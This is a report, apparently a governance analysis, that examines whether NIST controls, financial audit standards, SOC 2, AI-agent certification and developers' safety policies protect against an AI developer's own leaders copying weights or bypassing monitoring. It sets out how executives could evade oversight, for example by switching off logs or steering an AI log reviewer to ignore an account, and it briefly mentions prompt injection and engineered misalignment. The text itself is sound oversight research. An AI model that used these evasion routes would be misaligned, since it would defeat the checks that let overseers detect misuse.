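SP 800-37, NIST's Risk Management Framework, sets out the procedure, and the White House budget office requires agencies to follow it. The agency categorises the system, then selects and implements controls. Assessors test the controls, and an official decides whether the system may operate. The agency then monitors the system continuously. The official bases the decision on an authorization package. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* lists its contents as an executive summary, the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports, and a plan of action with milestones. An agency may not start or continue to run a system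 without a valid authorization.

### The authorizing official

Control CA-6, as reproduced on CSF Tools' *CA-6* page, requires the organisation to "assign a senior official as the authorizing official for the system". That official must authorize the system before it begins operating, and the organisation then renews the authorization at intervals it chooses. Authorizing officials are "both responsible and accountable" for the security and privacy risks of the systems they approve.

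The organisation therefore appoints the official, but CA-6 has no rule on how long the official serves or who can remove them. Presumably the head of the agency, or whoever made the appointment on the head's behalf, can also replace the official. CA-6 does not protect an official who refuses to accept a risk that the agency's head wants accepted, though employment law may.

The official must also oversee the system's budget or be responsible for the work the system supports. This is sensible, because an official with no budget could not pay to fix anything, but it means that the person who decides whether the system is safe enough to run is often the person who most needs it running. Authorizing officials can accept a risk that their own security staff rate as high, as happened at the Social Security Administration in 2025.

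Authorizing officials must be federal employees, which may be the most useful part of CA-6 for AI companies. Suppose a developer hosts a model for an agency, and the developer's executives can read the agency's queries. A federal official, not the developer's chief executive, must decide whether to accept that risk on the government's behalf. The company's leaders did not appoint and cannot dismiss this official, who can refuse to authorize the system until the developer closes off the access. But this veto covers only the agency's system, not the developer's research cluster. For organisations outside the federal government, CA-6 says only that they "may have similar processes", so a developer that adopts the catalogue voluntarily could make its own chief operating officer the authorizing official.

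According to NIST's FAQ on this step, the agency's senior privacy official must also review the authorization materials if a system processes personal information. A second senior person therefore sees the evidence, though reviewing it is a weaker check than being able to block the authorization.

### Controls that could bind a leader

The catalogue contains several controls that could stop a leader, or at least force the leader to involve more people.

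Dual authorization, AC-3(2), is the most direct of these controls. The organisation chooses certain commands, and the system carries them out only after two authorized people approve. If a developer included copying model weights and disabling monitoring, neither a founder with an old administrator account nor an engineer acting on the founder's orders could do either alone. The founder could still instruct two engineers. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. Rotation also gives some protection against a leader, because the leader can't rely on the same compliant pair each time and more employees will learn of the orders. However, AC-3(2) allows both approvers to be people the leader can dismiss. Requiring two approvals also slows work, and NIST advises organisations to consider the danger of delay where public safety needs an immediate response.

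AU-9(5) applies the same idea to audit logs. According to Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, a security vendor's copy of the control, two people must approve moving or deleting whichever logs the organisation specifies. An executive could not quietly have one administrator erase the record of what happened on Saturday night. But if the executive had the logging switched off on Friday, there would be no record to delete, and AU-9(5) would not apply. To prevent that, the developer would need to add the logging settings to the commands covered by AC-3(2), or adopt CM-5(4), which requires dual authorization for changes to the system.

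The separation of duties control, AC-5, requires an organisation to identify which duties different people should hold and to set their access rights to match. It would stop an executive from personally holding two conflicting duties, but not from commanding the people who hold them. An organisation could use AC-5 to require that different people request and approve security exceptions. This would affect executives more, but AC-5 lets the organisation choose which duties to separate.

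Under CA-2(1), independent assessors test the controls. In a related control on monitoring, NIST says that independent assessors should not assess their own work, act as managers or employees of the organisation they serve, or become its advocates. A chief executive therefore could not have the head of infrastructure assess the infrastructure. However, CA-2 requires the authorizing official, or a representative, to approve the assessment plan beforehand. The plan lists the controls to test, the methods and the members of the team. An official who did not want the executives' accounts examined could approve a plan that omitted them, and an honest assessor might never find a problem in those accounts.

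PM-12 calls for an insider threat programme, with a team from several disciplines to handle incidents. The programme could catch an executive who misuses a personal account, if the team is allowed to investigate executives. A related control, AC-2(13), requires the organisation to disable the accounts of people who pose a significant risk, including anyone who, according to reliable evidence, intends to use authorized access to cause harm. Its wording makes no exception for rank. But NIST considers close coordination between system administrators, lawyers, personnel managers and authorizing officials essential when disabling such accounts. If the suspect heads the organisation, most or all of these people work for the suspect.

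The last two controls change who accepts the risk. Under CA-6(1), several officials from the same organisation authorize the system jointly. NIST describes this as applying separation of duties and dual authorization to the authorization decision. A leader could no longer get a risk accepted by pressuring just one official, but a leader who outranks them all could pressure each of them.

CA-6(2) requires at least one of the authorizing officials to come from another organisation. Of the seven controls, this would be the hardest for a leader to get round, because the outside official's job does not depend on the leader. NIST seems to have had a different problem in mind, since it recommends the control for connected or shared systems in which outside organisations have a stake. The control would also suit a frontier developer, and the outside official might come from a regulator or from a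 government that depends on the model. This official would help authorize the system but might not hear about an order given six months later unless they also received the monitoring reports.

The table gives the baselines that include each control, according to SP 800-53B. It adds CA-6 for comparison.

| Control | What it requires | Baselines that include it |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2) | Two people approve chosen commands | None |
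| AU-9(5) | Two people approve moving or deleting chosen logs | None |
| AC-5 | Different people hold conflicting duties | Moderate, high |
| CA-2(1) | Independent assessors test the controls | Moderate, high |
| PM-12 | An insider threat programme | Outside the baselines; applies to the whole organisation |
| CA-6 | A senior official authorizes the system | Low, moderate, high |
| CA-6(1) | Several officials of one organisation authorize it jointly | None |
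| CA-6(2) | An outside official takes part in the authorization | None |

Every control in the table that would require a leader to get someone else's consent is optional, as are CM-5(4) and MP-6(7), which requires dual authorization for wiping storage media. An agency can therefore apply every control in the high baseline to a high-impact system and still let one person copy the system's most sensitive data or delete its logs. One official can also accept all of the remaining risk.

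SP 800-53B gives part of the reason in its list of assumptions that the baselines do not address, which includes "Insider threats exist within organizations." An organisation to which that assumption applies will probably need additional controls from the catalogue. It's hard to think of an organisation that could rule out insider threats. Perhaps the baselines don't address the assumption because they have to suit thousands of ordinary systems, and dual authorization is slow and expensive for a system that handles, say, office supplies. All three baselines do include insider threat training for staff. The same list also includes advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who stay inside a network for a long time). A frontier developer has reason to worry about both, so following NIST's advice would take it well beyond the high baseline.

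### Tailoring

Organisations can adjust a baseline through a process called tailoring. They can add or drop controls, set values that the controls leave open, or substitute a compensating control, a different measure that gives comparable protection. They may take cost, schedule and performance into account. NIST also accepts that a control may be inappropriate if it could interfere with the organisation's mission or business. An executive who complains that monitoring slows down an important experiment would be raising a kind of objection that NIST allows for.

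NIST states, however, that organisations do not remove controls arbitrarily, and it expects each decision to rest on a sound rationale and an explicit judgement about risk. Organisations have to account for every control in the baseline they selected, and if they drop one, they record the reason in the system's security and privacy plans. Agencies may not drop controls that a law or federal policy requires, and the White House budget office can forbid them to tailor particular controls.

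"Responsible officials within the organization" approve the reasons when they approve the plans, and nobody outside the organization has to agree. The authorizing official may well be one of these officials, since the plans are part of the package he or she decides on.

Suppose a developer voluntarily applies the high baseline to the cluster where it trains its models. The chief operating officer wants to drop separation of duties because the cluster has only four administrators. NIST gives almost exactly this case as an example, and suggests that a small organisation might use more frequent auditing, targeted training or stricter staff screening instead. The developer writes down the reason and the substitute, and somebody signs the document, so there is a record even if the reason was a pretext. An assessor can later ask whether the extra audits took place.

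Now suppose a security engineer at the same company proposes adding AC-3(2), so that no single person can copy the weights. The chief operating officer says no. The company must account for every control in the baseline, but AC-3(2) was never in it, so the plans can omit it without explanation. An assessor who works through the plans will test the controls the company selected and find them in order. The controls that would restrain a leader are therefore the easiest to leave out, because omitting them does not count as a departure from the standard.

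A contract or a law could reverse this without a new control, by making AC-3(2) and CA-6(2) compulsory for systems that store frontier model weights. The drafter would need to specify who the second approver may be and which commands require two approvers, because a company that chose its own list of commands could comply by requiring two people to approve something trivial.

### Would it notice an order to bypass?

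None of the seven controls identifies senior officials as a possible source of harm. AC-3(2) and PM-12 concern insiders in general, which an assessor may read as including an agency head or chief executive. The baselines, where most assessors would start, include training on insider threats but are not otherwise based on the assumption that such threats exist.

The catalogue includes controls that leaders cannot waive alone, but the baselines do not require them. Agency systems run by contractors are a partial exception, because a contractor's leaders cannot authorize their own system. The agency's leaders have no equivalent restraint unless the agency has adopted CA-6(2).

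SP 800-53 offers a somewhat better chance of detecting an executive's order than ISO/IEC 27001, with its yearly visits. All three baselines include continuous monitoring (CA-7) and an enhancement under which organisations watch for changes to a system that may affect its risk. If an engineer switched off a control on a Friday, a good monitoring programme might flag it by Monday. Someone would then have to find out why. NIST mentions that a root-cause analysis may be necessary to find "the specific control that has failed", but finding that control would not by itself identify the person who wanted it to fail. Red-team exercises under CA-8(2) could in principle include a fake order from an executive, but no baseline requires them.

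An agency cannot easily leave a federal system out of scope altogether, because it cannot lawfully run the system without an authorization. Its leaders can more easily narrow the assessment itself, because the authorizing official approves the plan for what the assessors will test. A private developer that uses the catalogue voluntarily can apply it to whichever systems it chooses.

Assessors report their findings first to the authorizing official, and monitoring results go to whomever the organisation names. If a company runs the system for an agency, this official is a federal employee outside the company. In an agency's own system, the official is a colleague or subordinate of the agency's leaders. Federal agencies also have inspectors general, whom NIST includes among the intended readers of SP 800-53B, but authorization does not require their consent. A developer that adopts the catalogue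 on its own has neither a federal official nor an inspector general, and its assessors' reports may go no further than the executive who approved the assessment plan.

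## Financial auditing, where management override is always a presumed risk

On every engagement, auditors of financial statements must allow for the possibility that the client's managers have overridden its controls. NIST's baselines, by contrast, do not assume that an organisation may contain insider threats.

COSO, whose work supplied many of SOC 2's criteria, defines management override as overruling prescribed policies or procedures "for illegitimate purposes", either for personal gain or to make the organisation's performance or compliance look better. This definition does not cover a chief executive who orders staff to bypass a procedure in good faith.

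### Why auditors presume the risk

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of US public companies. Its fraud standard, *AS 2401*, describes three conditions that are generally present when fraud occurs: an incentive or pressure, an opportunity, and a way for those involved to justify it to themselves. One of its examples of an opportunity is management's ability to override controls. Managers can alter records themselves, direct employees to commit the fraud, or ask employees for help. The controls may still appear to work, so an auditor can't conclude from this that nobody has overridden them.

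The PCAOB's risk assessment standard, *AS 2110*, requires auditors to include management override among the fraud risks they identify. When auditors ask managers about fraud, they must take into account that management is often in the best position to commit it.

Outside the United States, most auditors follow standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its fraud standard is ISA 240, and the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025) reproduces the revised text. According to ISA 240, auditors are more likely to miss a material misstatement from management fraud than one from employee fraud, because managers can often override the controls that would stop anyone else. Auditors must treat override as a fraud risk "irrespective of the auditor's assessment" of how serious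 it is. They must also presume a risk of fraud in how a company records revenue. They can rebut that presumption in limited circumstances, but ISA 240 has no such exception for override.

Under this rule, the chief operating officer in the risk register example could not have ended the matter by lowering a score, because a financial auditor must test for override even if they think the chief executive is entirely honest. The PCAOB also tells auditors not to assume that management is either honest or dishonest. Since the tests are the same at every company, nobody has to write down that a particular founder is under suspicion.

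### The three required procedures

Both standards require three kinds of test for override, even if nothing looks wrong. The examples below are invented.

The first test concerns journal entries, the records of changes to a company's accounts. Suppose a finance chief tells an accountant on the last day of the quarter to move $5 million from a rarely used liability account into revenue. The system records only the accountant's name. The PCAOB lists features that fraudulent entries often have, such as seldom-used accounts, round numbers, an author who doesn't normally make entries, and a date at the end of the period with little explanation. This entry has several, so a competent auditor should select it and ask for the supporting documents. The auditor must also ask people involved in financial reporting about unusual activity, which gives the accountant a chance to mention the order. Under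 ISA 240, the auditor needs evidence that the list of entries is complete, because a manager could otherwise remove suspicious ones before handing it over. The test is weaker against a false sale backed by a forged invoice, which may look like any other sale in the ledger.

In the second test, the auditor looks for bias in management's estimates. Suppose customers owe a company $200 million. Management expects not to collect 2% of that and sets aside $4 million, but the true figure turns out to be 5%, or $10 million, so the earlier profit was $6 million too high. A single error is weak evidence of bias, so the auditor compares the previous year's estimates with what happened and considers whether the errors suggest bias. This can expose manipulation that broke no access rule and had every required signature, because managers were entitled to make the estimates. But it can't easily separate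 dishonesty from optimism, as AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, the Australian version of the guidance to ISA 240, acknowledges, and it can't be done until the outcome is known.

The third test covers significant unusual transactions. Suppose a company sells $40 million of software to a newly formed firm two days before year-end, then buys it back in January. The contract is genuine and the right people approved it. Under AS 2401, the auditor reads the documents, checks the approvals, considers whether the buyer could pay, and evaluates whether the deal had a real business purpose. Warning signs include a buyer with undisclosed ties to the company, a quick reversal, and a deal that lets the company reach a financial target. An undisclosed side agreement could still mislead the auditor.

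The third test is the most interesting for security because approval alone doesn't satisfy it. In Openlane's SOC 2 example, one more signature would have satisfied the auditor. But a financial auditor has to find out why the company made an unusual deal, even if the deal has every required signature.

ISA 240 also requires auditors to include an element of unpredictability in the choice and timing of their procedures, so that managers can't easily anticipate them. PCAOB suggests surprise visits to count cash or inventory. NIST's assessors, by contrast, follow a plan that the authorizing official has already approved.

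### The audit committee's part

An auditor who suspects an executive of fraud needs someone else to report it to. At public companies this is the audit committee, a group of board members who oversee financial reporting. Under AS 2401, auditors should report fraud involving senior management directly to the committee before they issue their opinion. In some circumstances US law also requires a report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). ISA 240 also requires an auditor who suspects management of fraud to discuss with the board what further work the audit needs.

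According to the PCAOB, auditors also ask the audit committee about tips and complaints, and they ask the company's internal auditors whether they know of any instances of management override. Few questions in a security audit are as direct as the one about override.

The subtitle of AICPA's *Management override of internal controls* (2005), a pamphlet on audit committees' oversight of financial reporting, calls override "the Achilles' heel of fraud prevention." The audit committee matters because managers run the other controls. PCAOB notes that senior managers at smaller companies carry out more of the controls themselves, and suggests that such a company might rely on closer oversight by an audit committee that focuses on override. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer whose founders still have administrator accounts.

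But the committee may learn most of what it knows from people who report to the executives it is supposed to watch. *Fighting fraud* (2021) reports conversations in which leading chairs of European audit committees explained that boards rely first on management, including compliance staff and internal audit, to prevent and detect fraud.

### What changes from December 2026

The revised ISA 240 applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. For a company that reports by calendar year, the first audit under the new rules will cover 2027.

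The revision builds on the existing tests for override. According to the IAASB's *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements*, a fact sheet that shares the standard's title, the revision strengthened the requirements and guidance on journal entries, biased estimates and unpredictability in audit procedures. Auditors must now learn how the company's whistleblower programme works, if it has one, including how management and the board deal with allegations. They must design their tests without favouring evidence that supports management's account. Before finishing the audit, they must reconsider whether their assessment of the fraud risks still holds.

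Auditors of listed companies already describe the most significant matters from the audit in their published report. The revision also requires them to put any of these that relate to fraud under a heading that clearly identifies them as such. A SOC 2 report, by contrast, isn't public unless the company chooses to publish it.

In the United States, the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board approved a new fraud standard, SAS No. 151, on 20 August 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA Auditing Board OKs New Standard Clarifying Auditors’ Role in Detecting Fraud*). The board sets auditing standards for private companies, among others, so SAS No. 151 could apply to an unlisted AI developer. The major changes listed in AICPA's *New Auditing Standard Clarifies and Enhances CPAs’ Responsibilities Relating to Fraud* (2026) include the same duty to understand a whistleblower programme and further requirements on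 how auditors respond to suspected fraud and whom they tell, but management override is not among them.

The board kept its existing definition of fraud. It had already rejected ISA 240's broader one when it issued its draft in 2025, according to the Journal of Accountancy. ISA 240 defines fraud as an intentional act that uses deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage, which could cover an executive who secretly copies model weights. The difference has little practical effect here, because even under ISA 240 the auditor is concerned only with fraud that materially misstates the accounts. SAS No. 151 takes effect for periods ending on or after 15 December 2028. Firms may adopt it earlier, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *ASB approves standard on auditors’ responsibilities relating to fraud*.

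### How well auditors do this work

PCAOB staff continue to find "a large number of deficiencies" in how auditors examine journal entries, according to *Audit Focus* (2025). Among firms that audit smaller public companies, common failures include not checking that the list of entries was complete and not testing any of the entries the auditor had identified as meeting its own criteria for possible fraud. PCAOB doesn't give the share of audits with these faults, so they may be less common than the wording suggests.

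The SEC's own staff had similar complaints in 2022, which suggests that requiring auditors to presume a risk of override is not enough to make them sceptical. Their statement, *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, mentions insufficient testing of journal entries and failures to tell audit committees about fraud risks. The staff had also heard that auditors often open discussions of fraud by explaining what they are not responsible for, and found this "deeply concerning". They noted that clients may pressure auditors over deadlines or fees.

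Even careful auditors can miss fraud. The PCAOB admits that people who collude can give the auditor the same false explanation, and that auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not trained as experts in doing so. *Fighting fraud* reports that European committee chairs considered collusive fraud by top managers extremely difficult to detect and doubted that approaching every case with suspicion would help.

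These are good reasons to expect only modest results from copying the procedures, but they don't justify leaving the procedures out. Inspectors could criticise the auditors because the standard required specific tests and the auditors had skipped them. By contrast, SOC 2's criteria do not require an accountant to consider what an executive might have ordered.

### Would the method work for security?

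AI developers also have financial audits, but AS 2401 covers theft only if it makes the financial statements misleading. If a chief executive copies the weights of an unreleased model, the accounts may remain accurate. Financial auditors do look at some computer controls. The PCAOB has them consider whether IT staff have more access than their duties require, and the AUASB lists exploiting weak controls over event logs as one way managers carry out override. But auditors focus on systems that affect the accounts, which probably don't include a research cluster's query logs.

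Applying the three procedures to security would be harder than it looks, partly because security logs differ from accounting records. In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction affects at least two accounts and the totals have to agree, so a manager who wants to inflate profit usually has to make a false entry, which the auditor can find. An executive who has logging switched off leaves a gap instead of a false entry, and a software fault could equally have caused the gap. Auditors can also check that a list of journal entries is complete by testing whether the entries account for the change between the opening and closing balances. An access log has no balances, so checking that it is complete would require another record to compare it with.

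Security also lacks an agreed measure of misstatement. Accounting rules define what the accounts should show, and auditors judge whether a departure is large enough to matter. Nobody has an equivalent way to measure the harm from an executive spending ten minutes with an unmonitored model. But financial auditors don't rely on size alone. According to AUASB, even an otherwise insignificant fraud is ordinarily material if senior management committed it. Security auditors could likewise treat any executive order to bypass controls as serious, without first measuring the harm.

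The review of past estimates is the hardest of the three to transfer to security audits. A company learns within a year or so whether its estimate of unpaid bills was right. If it rates the likelihood of misuse by its chief executive at 1 out of 5, it may never find out that the rating was wrong, particularly if the misuse included turning off the logs.

A private developer may also have no audit committee to receive the findings. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies listed on an exchange to provide a way to report accounting concerns anonymously, as SEC staff point out, but it doesn't cover unlisted companies or security concerns. ISA 240 doesn't require a separate report to the board if every board member also manages the company, so at a developer run entirely by its founders, the auditor might have only the founders to tell.

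Because of these differences, security auditors would need different tests for management override, but the case for presuming it is about as strong as in financial auditing. Financial auditors presume it because managers have authority over the people who operate the controls, and a chief executive has the same authority over engineers as over accountants.

The presumption in financial auditing does not carry over to SOC 2, because AS 2401 and ISA 240 apply to audits of financial statements and accountants perform SOC 2 examinations under AICPA's separate attestation standards. Those standards could contain their own presumption, but there is little sign of one. Neither the common criteria nor the opinion on METR's controls mentions management override. This evidence is indirect and does not rule out a presumption, since any such duty on the accountant would belong in the attestation standards,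 not in the criteria.

Accountants can examine controls with override in mind. Under an earlier text of PCAOB's standard on audits of internal control over financial reporting, the auditor evaluates the controls meant to address "the risk of management override of other controls". Such an audit judges a company's controls as well as its figures, so it is a closer model for SOC 2 than the audit of the accounts. AICPA's Auditing Standards Board has a good opportunity to borrow from it when updating the core attestation standards, one of the board's priorities for 2026 and 2027, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*.

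## What AI developers' certificates, security policies and laws cover

Leading AI developers hold several of the certificates and attestations described above, mostly for products they sell to other companies. A leader who wanted to misuse an AI system would probably be more interested in things customers never see, such as unreleased models, the clusters that train them and the stored weights. Developers cover these mainly in voluntary safety policies, and California, New York and the European Union have begun to make parts of those policies legally binding.

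### Certificates for products

OpenAI publishes the most detailed list, *Product compliance status* (2026), which was updated on 28 July and covers eight business products and two government ones. The business products include several versions of ChatGPT, the coding assistant Codex, and the API, through which outside programmers build on OpenAI's models. Six of the eight are in scope for SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and the privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701, and the other two are in scope for two of the three. The list has no entry for training systems, stored weights, or employees' use of unreleased models.

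OpenAI's two government products come under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorizing cloud services, which uses NIST's catalogue of controls. A federal official, not the company's leaders, therefore accepts the products' risk on an agency's behalf.

OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers the year to 30 June 2026, according to the company's *Trust Portal*. It is a type 2 report, unlike METR's, and covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy.

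A product audit can still cover some of the relevant controls. The weights of a released model have to be on the servers that answer customers' requests, so an accountant examining the API might well test who can log in to those servers. The accountant could then find an old administrator account that a founder had kept there, but the same founder's account on the research cluster could easily be outside the examination.

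Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API. It doesn't mention research systems, though an ISO certificate can cover more than the products it is advertised for.

The other large developers' certificates also cover services that businesses use. Google's mainly cover Google Cloud, whose audited services include the platform companies use to access its Gemini models. xAI has told programmers that its service is SOC 2 Type 2 compliant. Meta, which for years gave away the weights of its main models, has obtained a SOC 2 report on the service businesses use to send WhatsApp messages.

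None of these public descriptions covers training systems, unreleased weights or the internal use of unreleased models. This is unsurprising, because a bank that buys ChatGPT wants to know what happens to its data and has little reason to pay for an audit of OpenAI's research cluster.

### What outsiders can read

These public pages show which products a developer has had audited, against which standard and sometimes for what period. OpenAI has also published its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and Anthropic its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. But a certificate is short and doesn't show how many people have administrator accounts, whether the chief executive is one of them, or what the auditor did to check.

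A SOC 2 Type 2 report is much more informative, because it describes the accountant's tests and any exceptions they found. OpenAI restricts its report to authenticated users of the portal, and Anthropic asks customers to request copies. Companies have a fair reason to restrict access, since a detailed account of the controls could help an attacker. As a result, the reports' readers are mostly customers, who usually agree to keep them confidential.

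Auditors may have examined a frontier developer's research systems. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, includes regular validation by outside auditors among its security controls for highly capable models. Such an audit might cover the model weights thoroughly, and might even test what happens when an executive asks for an exemption, but the public has no way to tell.

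### A new certification for AI agents

In October 2026 the AICPA announced an assurance certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that combines standards, audits and insurance for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). The partners present it as the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The Journal of Accountancy reports that it is still in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

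AIUC-1 mainly concerns how an agent behaves. One of KPMG's own products went through more than 900 technical tests to obtain the certificate (KPMG, 2026). The tests covered problems such as hallucinations (confident false statements) and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The results are useful to a buyer, but an agent could pass every test even if the company's chief executive reads customers' conversations.

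The standard covers more than the agent's behaviour. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a vendor's listing of the January 2026 version, shows 49 controls under six headings, including accountability. In principle, a control on accountability could require someone other than the chief executive to approve a change to the agent. The SOC 2 half includes the criterion on an independent board and the optional point about fraud by management. But the partners have announced nothing that treats leaders as a presumed risk, the way financial auditors do, and a certificate for one agent is unlikely to include controls on the laboratory that trained the underlying model.

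### Anthropic's treatment of insiders

Anthropic has publicly changed which insiders it promises to protect against. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Earlier versions centered on AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. The third level, ASL-3, included a security standard meant to stop most attackers from stealing model weights.

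In October 2024, before any model needed ASL-3, Anthropic described the controls it planned, and Anthropic (2026), a history of the policy, still includes that description. The plans included multi-party authorization for access to weights and an end to "persistent, high-privilege access". Employees would get temporary access with the fewest permissions necessary, after giving a reason and getting approval. Multi-party authorization resembles NIST's dual authorization, and it would bind a founder too if Anthropic applied it to everyone. However, Anthropic called these plans non-binding and gave oversight of its security programmes to an Executive Risk Council "sponsored by executive leadership".

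In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by excluding "sophisticated insiders" and insiders compromised by a state from its scope. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access, although the word suggests unusual technical skill. The definition covered any insider who had persistent access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access to them. Many engineers would meet it, and so would a chief executive who could request an account, even one who could not write code. Read literally, it might also cover executives at the cloud companies whose machines run Anthropic's models, although Anthropic may not have intended that.

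The protection that Anthropic promised under ASL-3 therefore did not cover executives with such access. If one of them had taken a model's weights, the theft would not in itself have shown that Anthropic had failed to meet its own standard. The exclusion did not permit executives to take the weights, and Anthropic could still have had controls that would have stopped them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, is worded very differently. It separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations include an argument that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would not gain much ability to cause catastrophic harm. To support it, a developer would probably need an internal usage policy, and enough compartmentalization, controls or monitoring to stop employees and contractors,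 "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round it.

The recommendation addresses this subject directly. Unlike the definition of risk in ISO/IEC 27001, it clearly covers harm done with the model, including through internal tools that have fewer restrictions than the public product. It also covers unauthorized changes to models. A separate recommendation asks for a strong argument that nobody has deliberately trained a model with dangerous goals. A secret loyalty could fall under either recommendation.

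The recommendation applies only above a high threshold, when AI can replace all of a company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when automation has dramatically accelerated AI progress. A leader could do a good deal of harm with AI below that threshold. Anthropic also states that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because it might then fall behind less careful competitors. That concern is reasonable for something like a long pause in training, but it is much less persuasive for a rule that two people must approve the chief executive's access to the weights, since following the rule would take very little time.

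Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold, called "eyes on everything", is to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for, among other things, "concerning behavior by insiders". Anthropic specifies that insiders can be humans or AI systems, but doesn't mention executives here. An automated reviewer has some advantages over a junior employee, since it has no career to protect and can read every entry. But a chief executive who controlled both its instructions and who receives its alerts could have it ignore one account.

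The plan is also not a firm promise, because it comes partly from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals the company describes as public aims it will grade itself against rather than hard commitments. Anthropic also promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but at least in their 2025 form these did not cover sophisticated insiders. As currently worded, Anthropic's recommendations for everyone include protection against a chief executive, but it is doubtful that the protections it promises for itself do.

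### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes information about the systems that its product certificates seem to leave out. The table of contents of its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists entries on unreleased models, the monitoring of internal use and the security of model weights. It also lists a section arguing that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low, a topic close to secret loyalties. Like a SOC 2 assertion, these reports are management's own account, so their value to an outsider depends on who checks them.

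For the highest threshold, the policy calls for at least one expert and disinterested outside reviewer. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, the power to request such reviews and to approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic says the Trust must also receive regular briefings. This is better than the usual arrangement, in which the people being reviewed hire the reviewer, as long as the chief executive cannot choose the trustees. The company has also set up channels for employees to report possible breaches of the policy, and it bans retaliation against those who do. Employees told to switch off the "eyes on everything" logs could use these channels if the order breached the policy, but it might not.

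### Other developers' frameworks

The frameworks that other developers published in 2025 cover insiders in less detail. xAI aimed for security sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. A rogue executive fits that description, though the phrase suggests a criminal gang. Meta proposed limiting access to its riskiest models to a small group of experts or a core research team, but did not specify whether this would include its chief executive. Google DeepMind recommended a security level for each dangerous capability, using levels from RAND, an American research organisation.

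### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights has greatly influenced how developers write about security. It defines five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker, from amateurs at the first to the most capable states at the fifth. A developer at Security Level 3 should probably be able to stop cybercrime syndicates and insider threats, and RAND's examples include disgruntled employees. RAND also recommends that developers give fewer people access to the weights and set up insider threat programmes.

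The definition doesn't exclude a chief executive. But the classes rank attackers by what RAND calls operational capacity, roughly their money, skill, staff and time. A third-class operation is comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months on a budget of up to $1 million. This scale is useful for comparing hackers, but it doesn't measure authority over the defenders. A chief executive needs no budget to steal the weights if an engineer will copy them on request. A developer could therefore build defences good enough to frustrate a foreign intelligence service and still have no protection against an order from its own chief executive.

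The levels describe how hard it is to steal a model's weights. They don't cover misuse by an executive who queries the model without supervision but leaves the weights where they are.

In July 2026, RAND extended the approach to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal them and again proposes five security levels. Controls on insider risk and formal classification of secrets begin at the third level. The summary of the findings doesn't distinguish executives from other insiders.

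Insights are harder to protect from a company's leaders than model weights are. Weights are a very large file, and a system can block copying until a second person approves it. An insight may take only a few lines of code or a short conversation to pass on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalization the central principle, so that few people know any whole secret and each person learns only what the job requires. Applied strictly, this would keep many secrets from the chief executive, who seldom needs the details of a training method. In practice, a chief executive can usually claim a need to know almost anything, so someone would need the power to refuse those requests.

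The top two levels would affect executives more than most staff, since they could involve intensive vetting and limits on travel, remote work and communication. A company might impose these rules on its researchers but exempt executives who travel to meet investors. RAND's framework describes the protection that a given insight would need against a given adversary, but the organisation decides which insights to protect, so its leaders would make that choice too.

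### The European code

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that regulation in California, New York and the European Union built on developers' voluntary frameworks. These rules largely require developers to write such a framework, publish some or all of it, and follow it.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. Those duties include adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and the hardware they run on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, but the AI Act still applies to it.

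Under that chapter, each developer sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand, which must include insider threats. The measures include access controls on unreleased weights, and background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to those weights. An executive is usually an employee, so the wording can cover leaders. But it doesn't require the developer to consider leaders as a possible insider threat, and a company could meet the background-check clause by vetting its chief executive once, on appointment.

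Unlike the product certificates, the code covers unreleased models and has signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which can ask why a security goal treats only junior staff as insiders. The code also calls for assurance to the board or a similar independent body on how well the developer manages severe risks.

### California and New York

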